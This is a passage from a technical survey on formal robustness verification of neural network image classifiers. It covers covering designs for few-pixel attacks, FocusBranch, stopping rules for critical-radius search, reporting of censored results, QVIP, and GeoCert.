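784 × 783 × 782 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 80,007,984.

At 1,000 queries per second, checking them all would take 22 hours. For t = 4, the 15.6 billion sets would take half a year, and for t = 5, the 2.4 trillion sets would take 77 years.

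### Covering many pixel sets with one query

A proof for a box in which 50 pixels can change freely also covers every set of 3 pixels among those 50, and there are 19,600 such sets. The verifier can therefore query larger sets of pixels, called blocks, as long as every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Such a collection of blocks is a covering. With 7 pixels and t = 2, there are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three are enough:

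{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

An image of 784 pixels has 80,007,984 sets of three pixels (t = 3), and a block of 50 pixels contains 19,600 of them. A covering with blocks of this size therefore needs at least 4,083 blocks. Real coverings are larger because the blocks overlap, so some sets are covered more than once.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier tool, Calzone, uses this idea. Calzone sends each block to GPUPoly. If the proof fails, Calzone covers that block with smaller blocks and tries again. If a block of only t pixels fails, an exact solver decides it, so the method is complete. As with feature slices, larger blocks mean fewer queries but more failures. Calzone tests 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels to estimate success rates and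 times, then uses these estimates to plan the sequence of block sizes.

For t = 5, Calzone's coverings contain 8.4 times as many blocks as the best known lower bound for blocks of equal size. Finite geometry gives much better coverings, but only for certain numbers of pixels. CoVerD, the tool of Shapira and colleagues, starts with a geometric covering for a larger image and deletes the extra pixels from every block. If only pixels 4 to 7 remain in the example above, the blocks become {4,5,7}, {4,6}, {5,6}, {6,7} and three single pixels, and they still cover every pair. The blocks now differ in size, so the lower bound for equal blocks no longer applies, and CoVerD's coverings for t = 5 were 15% below it. On average, CoVerD verified robust balls 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5.

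Both tools let all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removes this slack from the linear bounds. Changing t pixels can lower a linear function by at most the sum of the t largest contributions. If five pixels can lower it by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the box bound subtracts 15, but for t = 2 the correct amount is 9. This bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

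The tighter bound makes it harder to reuse proofs when t increases. If a verifier has proven robustness for a box in which 50 pixels change freely, the result doesn't depend on t, so a run at t + 1 can skip any block inside that box. But a proof that allows only t of the 50 pixels to change doesn't cover t + 1 changes.

### FocusBranch

In a covering, each block must contain all t changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. It describes each case by a set S of pixels and a level l, and allows at most t − l changed pixels outside S, so if exactly t pixels change, at least l of them are in S. For example, the case ({v}, 1) contains every perturbation that changes pixel v and up to t − 1 others anywhere in the image. For t = 5, one proof for this case covers 15.5 billion sets of pixels.

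```
1. choose a starting level from sampled cases; put its first case on a list
2. take a case (S, l) from the list and bound the margin
       bound positive:              close the case
       S has more than l pixels:    replace S with smaller sets that
                                    together cover every l pixels of S
       S has exactly l pixels, l < t:  create a case for each way of adding
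                                    one pixel to S, and raise l by 1
       S has exactly t pixels:      use an exact solver;
                                    stop if it finds a counterexample
3. when the list is empty, the network is robust at t
```

Suppose the image has 8 pixels and t = 4. The case ({1,3,7,8}, 2) splits into cases with S = {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which together contain every pair from the original set. The case ({1,3}, 2) has no spare pixels, so it splits into six cases at level 3, one for each of the other pixels.

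The bound adds the l largest contributions from S to the t − l largest from the remaining pixels. If pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 can lower the margin by 9, 8, 7 and 6, and pixels 1, 7, 3 and 8 by 3, 2, 1 and 1, the bound for the whole ball subtracts 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30. For the case ({1,3,7,8}, 2), it subtracts 3 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 22, because at least two of the four changes must be in S.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per query. The table compares FocusBranch with CoVerD using the tighter bound. Two of the networks were tested only at t = 3.

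| t | Candidates | Proven by FocusBranch | Proven by CoVerD with the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

Candidates exclude images with a known counterexample of at most t changed pixels, so the percentages are not robustness rates. At t = 5, the 11 networks classified 1,058 images correctly. About 30% of these had a known counterexample, FocusBranch proved 61% robust, and the remaining 9% were candidates without a proof.

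The new way of splitting cases explains only part of the improvement. On one fully connected network at t = 5, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 candidates. It still proved 56 when Deng and colleagues forced it to start at level t, which is the decomposition CoVerD uses. CoVerD with the tighter bound proved 31. Much of the difference between 56 and 31 probably comes from bounding many cases at once on the graphics processor, which CoVerD cannot do. On convolutional networks, the planner rarely chose a lower starting level, and Deng and colleagues attribute the benefit there to batching.

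Each increase in t makes the problem much harder. On a network with 384 neurons, the average time for a successful proof rose from 0.5 seconds at t = 4 to 5.4 at t = 5 and 53.5 at t = 6. Trying t = 1, 2, 3, ... in order therefore adds little to the total time, and each success gives a usable result. The upper bound on t should come from an attack, because FocusBranch works through its cases level by level and may take a long time to reach the small sets where the exact solver can find a counterexample.

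## When to stop and what may then be claimed

A search over the number of changed pixels can end with an exact radius, because no whole number lies between t and t + 1. If the radius can be any real number, the search needs a stopping rule, and what the result proves depends on which rule ended the search.

### What each rule proves

| The search stops because | This proves | This leaves open |
|---|---|---|
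| the verifier has proven the target size | ε* is at least the target | how far ε* lies beyond it |
| the bracket is narrower than the tolerance | ε* lies in the bracket | where in the bracket |
| a slice of the smallest allowed size failed | the range before that slice is robust | whether the slice contains a violation |
| it has completed a fixed number of rounds | robustness up to the largest proven radius | how close that radius is to ε* |
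| the time budget has run out | robustness up to the largest proven radius | how close that radius is to ε* |

If a user asks whether a network is robust at 0.1 and the verifier proves that it is, the critical radius ε* could be 0.101 or 0.3. The proof may be all the user needs, for instance if the camera's noise never exceeds 0.1. But the user chose 0.1, so it shouldn't count as a measured critical radius when comparing networks.

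The tolerance rule locates ε* only if a counterexample was found at the upper end of the bracket. If an incomplete verifier merely failed to prove robustness there, ε* may be much larger.

### How long bisection takes

Suppose bisection starts with a bracket of width w, and let δ be the tolerance. Each conclusive query leaves at most half the bracket, or less if it returns a counterexample closer to x₀ than the midpoint. After n of them the width is at most w/2ⁿ. This is no more than δ once

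n ≥ log₂(w/δ),

so bisection ends after at most ⌈log₂(w/δ)⌉ conclusive queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. Narrowing a bracket from 0.4 to 0.000001 takes 19. The lower end is always a proven radius and the upper end always the distance of a counterexample, so ε* stays between them throughout.

The proof counts only conclusive queries, and any number of timeouts can occur between two of them. If every query between two radii c and d times out, and ε* lies between them, the lower end cannot rise above c. The upper end can fall below d only if a query at a larger radius returns a counterexample closer than d. This happened in the ε* = 0.053 example, and it is why only the time budget guarantees that the algorithm by Elsaleh and colleagues ends.

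A search over a finite set of radii is also guaranteed to end if it never repeats a radius. Bosman and colleagues use a grid of 200 radii, so such a search makes at most 200 queries, even if many time out. This limits only the number of queries, and the bracket may still contain many undecided grid points when the search ends.

With a complete verifier, longer time limits restore the original guarantee in principle. If a query needs t seconds and the search doubles the limit after each timeout, the failed attempts take less than t + t/2 + t/4 + ... = 2t seconds in total. The successful attempt takes another t, so the search spends less than 3t on that query. Every query then gets an answer, and bisection ends after the number of answers calculated above. Near ε*, however, t can be years, so a practical search still needs an overall time limit. Elsaleh and colleagues use growing limits when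 they split an input region, starting at 5 seconds and allowing 1.5 times as long after each split, with an overall limit of 1,200 seconds.

### When the smallest slice fails

VeeP, the slicing procedure of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, stops when it cannot verify a slice of diameter δ_MIN and assumes that the slice contains a counterexample. Their proof that the result is "precise up to δ_MIN" assumes that the verifier loses no precision on a slice that small.

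The assumption is plausible. Relaxation errors shrink with the slice, so a failure at δ_MIN = 0.00001 usually means that the margin is close to zero. A margin close to zero can still be positive, though. Suppose two separate neurons compute the same value, and the margin at brightness change t is

m(t) = 0.000001 + ReLU(t − 0.1) − ReLU(t − 0.1).

The two terms cancel, so the margin is 0.000001 for every t and the network is robust over the whole range. Suppose the proven part ends at 0.099995. The next slice, of diameter δ_MIN, reaches 0.100005, and both neurons are unstable on it. DeepPoly's bounds allow the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs 0.000005, which gives a lower bound of −0.000004. The query fails, so VeeP stops, assuming a counterexample that does not exist. If the previous slice had ended at exactly 0.1, both neurons would have been stable in the next one, and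 VeeP could have continued to its target.

In the published results for saturation changes on ResNetTiny, VeeP proved 98% of the target diameter on average, while lazy splitting proved 100% with the same verifier. VeeP therefore stopped too early on at least one image, leaving out a range that the verifier could prove. The averages do not show whether a δ_MIN slice failed or the run reached the 90-minute limit. VeeP took 5.6 minutes on average, so at most 3 of the 50 runs can have reached the limit.

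A complete verifier could check whether the assumption holds. Few neurons change state on a slice of diameter 0.00001, so the query should usually be fast. A counterexample would give a valid upper bound, and a proof would let VeeP continue from the end of the slice.

Each target in these experiments was the size of a known counterexample, so an upper bound was already available. For lightness on AlexNetTiny, the average target was 0.16 and VeeP proved 93% of it. A run with these values would have proven robustness up to about 0.149 and had a counterexample at 0.16, leaving a gap of 0.011, more than 1,000 times δ_MIN.

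Elsaleh and colleagues treat timeouts similarly when they look for a small set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. If the verifier times out while testing whether a pixel can be freed, their procedure keeps the pixel fixed, as it would after a counterexample. The final set is still proven sufficient, because fixing an extra pixel only shrinks the region. But the set may not be minimal, since a longer run might have shown that the pixel could be freed.

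### Reporting the bracket

A correct report gives the largest proven radius, the distance of the nearest counterexample if there is one, and the gap between them. In the example with ε* = 0.053 and timeouts within 0.002 of it, the search had the following result after 13 timeouts:

- proven robust up to 0.0507 in the max norm
- counterexample at 0.0553
- gap of 0.0046, with queries in between timing out

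The lower end was 0.05078125. Reporting it as 0.051 would overstate the radius the verifier had proven, so lower ends should be rounded down and upper ends up. The midpoint is a reasonable estimate of ε*, with an error of at most half the gap, but it is not a certified radius.

The report should also include the counterexample, so that others can check the upper end, and name the verifier and the arithmetic used to establish the lower end. If the search started from an assumed upper end and never found a counterexample, the report should state that no upper bound was established.

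Bosman and colleagues note that in theory the critical radius and the smallest distortion that fools the network differ negligibly. In practice, searching on a grid leaves a gap of at least one grid step between them, and timeouts and memory errors widen it.

### Averages when some searches are unfinished

A radius is right-censored if the search shows only that it is at least some value. This happens when a search proves its target, or runs out of time before finding a counterexample. Censoring can distort an average over a dataset considerably. Take five images, two of which have unfinished searches:

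| Image | True critical radius | Proven radius | Nearest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.06 | none |

For the first three images, the bracket is too narrow to matter. The true average is 0.08. Leaving out the unfinished searches gives 0.04, because this excludes the images with the largest radii. Averaging the proven radii gives 0.046, which is also too low but is a valid lower bound on the true average. These results give no upper bound on the average, since the radius of image E could be anything above 0.06. The median, however, must lie between 0.05 and 0.06, whatever the radii of D and E are.

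To test QVIP, their verifier for quantized networks, Zhang and colleagues searched for the critical radius of 100 MNIST images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, on two versions of a network with 64 hidden neurons. They allowed two hours per search and averaged only over the searches that finished.

| Precision of the weights | Finished searches | Average radius (finished) | Average time (finished) |
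|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 68 | 9 | 1,042 s |
| 4 bits | 59 | 5 | 1,007 s |

They conclude that the 6-bit network is more robust on these images. That is probably right, but the averages do not prove it. If the unfinished 6-bit searches also had an average radius of 9, the 41 unfinished 4-bit searches would need an average of about 15 to close the gap. This is possible, because the unfinished images may differ systematically from the others.

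The times are censored too, because the averages leave out unfinished searches. The 4-bit network looked slightly faster only because more of its slow searches were left out. Counting each unfinished search as two hours raises the averages to about 3,010 seconds for the 6-bit network and 3,550 seconds for the 4-bit network.

A statistical model can use the unfinished searches. Bosman and colleagues found support for a log-normal distribution of critical radii, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve, on 11 of 12 MNIST networks. Let F(r) be the proportion of images with critical radii below r under such a distribution. In the fit, a bracket [a, b] contributes the probability F(b) − F(a), and a search without a counterexample contributes 1 − F(a). This assumes that how a search ended gives no information about ε* beyond the bracket. It also assumes that the chosen distribution is right,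 but Bosman and colleagues found that the critical radii of most of their adversarially trained networks were not log-normal. Those networks also tend to have the most timeouts, which is where such a model would be most useful.

### Exact radii for quantized networks

Because the radius of a quantized network is a whole number, bisection finds the critical radius exactly, provided the verifier is complete.

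QVIP is complete because it encodes the network's rounding exactly. Each neuron in a quantized network computes a weighted sum, rounds it to the nearest integer and limits the result to a fixed range. QVIP introduces one binary variable for every value the neuron can output. Linear constraints ensure that exactly one of them is 1, that the neuron outputs the corresponding value, and that the weighted sum lies in the interval that rounds to it. Before each query, interval bounds remove the values that the neuron cannot reach at the current radius. An integer programming solver then searches for a violation.

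The search tests radius 1, then 10, 20, 30 and so on until a query finds a violation. It then bisects the interval between the last two radii tested to find the critical radius. If the critical radius is 9, the search tests 1, 10, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The tests at 9 and 10 are both necessary, because no other pair of answers can establish the result.

Those two queries are also likely to be among the hardest. On a network with 100 hidden neurons and 6-bit weights, QVIP answered 97% of queries at radius 2, 28% at radius 10 and 92% at radius 30. Zhang and colleagues attribute the dip to the radius being close to the robustness boundary. The difficulty of queries near the boundary explains much of the difference between fixed-radius tests and searches. On the 6-bit network in the table above, QVIP answered at least 94% of the queries at each of six fixed radii, with different images at each radius.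 It finished only 68% of the searches, because each search had to answer the queries next to its own image's boundary. Each search also had only two hours for all its queries, the same limit that applied to a single query in the fixed-radius tests.

Zhang and colleagues note that binary search finds the maximum radius of an ordinary network only if the radii are restricted to fixed-point values. For 8-bit images with pixels scaled to [0, 1], the natural choice is multiples of 1/255. A proof at 9/255 covers every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most 9 steps. But a counterexample at 10/255 may have pixel values between two steps. It is then not a valid 8-bit image, and the critical radius for 8-bit images could be larger.

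### Minimising the distance directly

Instead of asking whether a given ball contains a violation, a solver can look for the nearest one:

minimise ε
subject to −ε ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i,
the constraints that describe the network, and
m(x) ≤ 0.

The radius is now a variable, so the search needs no schedule. The last condition allows ties because solvers cannot handle strict inequalities between real numbers, so the result is the distance to the nearest tie. This distance equals ε* unless the margin touches zero there without becoming negative, in which case it is smaller than ε* but still a safe radius.

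Branch and bound can solve this problem by keeping the smallest distance found so far. It closes a case if the case contains no violation or if its lower bound on the distance is no better than that record. Take the two-neuron network with x₀ at the origin, and suppose the search already knows the counterexample (0.6, 0):

1. Neither neuron active: the margin is 1, so the case contains no violation.
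2. Both active: the margin is 1 − 2x₁, so the nearest tie is at x₁ = 0.5. The record falls from 0.6 to 0.5.
3. Only the first active: a tie needs x₁ + x₂ = 1, so one coordinate must be at least 0.5. This doesn't improve on the record.
4. Only the second active: a tie needs x₁ − x₂ = 1, and again the distance is at least 0.5.

The search returns 0.5, the exact critical radius. If it stops early, it still produces a bracket around that radius. The upper end is the record, and the lower end is the smaller of the record and the smallest lower bound among the open cases.

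A single optimisation avoids restarting the search for each radius, but its relaxations are looser than those of a query at a smaller fixed radius, because the optimiser has to use neuron ranges that are valid for every distance up to the best found so far.

In the published comparisons, no method is best overall. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried maximising the radius directly with their integer encoding, but in preliminary results this worked only on small networks, so QVIP uses repeated queries. Bosman and colleagues (2025) describe two tools that optimise directly for ordinary networks: MIPVerify (2019), which uses mixed-integer programming, and MarabouOpt (2023), which adapts the Marabou verifier to find the smallest adversarial distortion. They report that the two are complementary and that MarabouOpt solves more instances on some benchmarks. They chose repeated queries for their own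 study because any verifier can answer them, including newer ones that support other types of layer.

### Growing a ball through the linear regions

GeoCert, another exact method for ReLU networks, visits the regions of inputs on which the network is linear, in order of their distance from x₀. Each region corresponds to one combination of neuron states, and its flat sides, called facets, are where a neuron switches state. Because the network is continuous, neighbouring regions share whole facets. GeoCert stops at the first decision boundary, where another class scores the same as y.

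```
1. explore the region that contains x₀
2. take the nearest item from the list
3. decision boundary:  return its distance
   facet:              explore the region behind it, unless already explored
4. go to 2

to explore a region:  add each of its facets to the list, with its distance from x₀;
                      do the same for any decision boundary inside the region
```

In the two-neuron network, both neurons are active at x₀ = (0.2, 0). The decision boundary in this region is at x₁ = 0.5, which is 0.3 away from x₀. The region's two facets are nearer, so GeoCert has to search the regions behind them first.

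| Nearest item | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| facet where the first neuron switches off | 0.1 | the region behind it has a boundary at 0.5 and another facet at 0.2 |
| facet where the second neuron switches off | 0.1 | the region behind it also has a boundary at 0.5 and a facet at 0.2 |
| facet where the remaining neuron switches off | 0.2 | the region behind it has no boundary |
| second facet of the same region | 0.2 | already explored |
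| decision boundary at x₁ = 0.5 | 0.3 | return 0.3 |

To prove that the result is correct, let x* be the nearest point on any decision boundary, at distance d*, and draw a straight line from x₀ to x*. Every point on the line is within d* of x₀. The line crosses a series of regions, and each facet it crosses contains a point of the line, so that facet is also within d*. (If the line runs through a corner, facets that contain the corner link the regions around it, so the same holds.)

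Until GeoCert takes a boundary at distance d*, the list always contains an item within d*:

- If some region along the line is still unexplored, consider the first one. GeoCert has explored the region before it, so the facet between them was added to the list. It must still be there, because taking it would have led GeoCert to explore the region behind it.
- If GeoCert has explored every region along the line, the list contains the boundary through x*, at distance d*.

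GeoCert always takes the nearest item, so it never takes one farther away than d*. By the choice of x*, no decision boundary is nearer than d*. The first boundary GeoCert takes is therefore at distance exactly d*. If a boundary exists, GeoCert reaches one, because the network has finitely many regions and it explores each at most once.

The same argument makes early stopping safe. No item taken from the list is farther away than d*, so the largest distance among the items taken so far is a certified radius. In the example, a user who stopped GeoCert after the third item would know that the network is robust up to 0.2.

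The drawback is that GeoCert has to explore every region it reaches before the nearest boundary, whereas branch and bound can prove many regions robust with a single bound. In the network made of ten copies of the two-neuron network, each copy has four regions that meet at the origin. If x₀ is at the origin, GeoCert has to explore all 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of these regions before it reaches the boundary at 0.5. Branch and bound proves robustness up to 0.33 with one node and up to 0.49 with 118,097 nodes.
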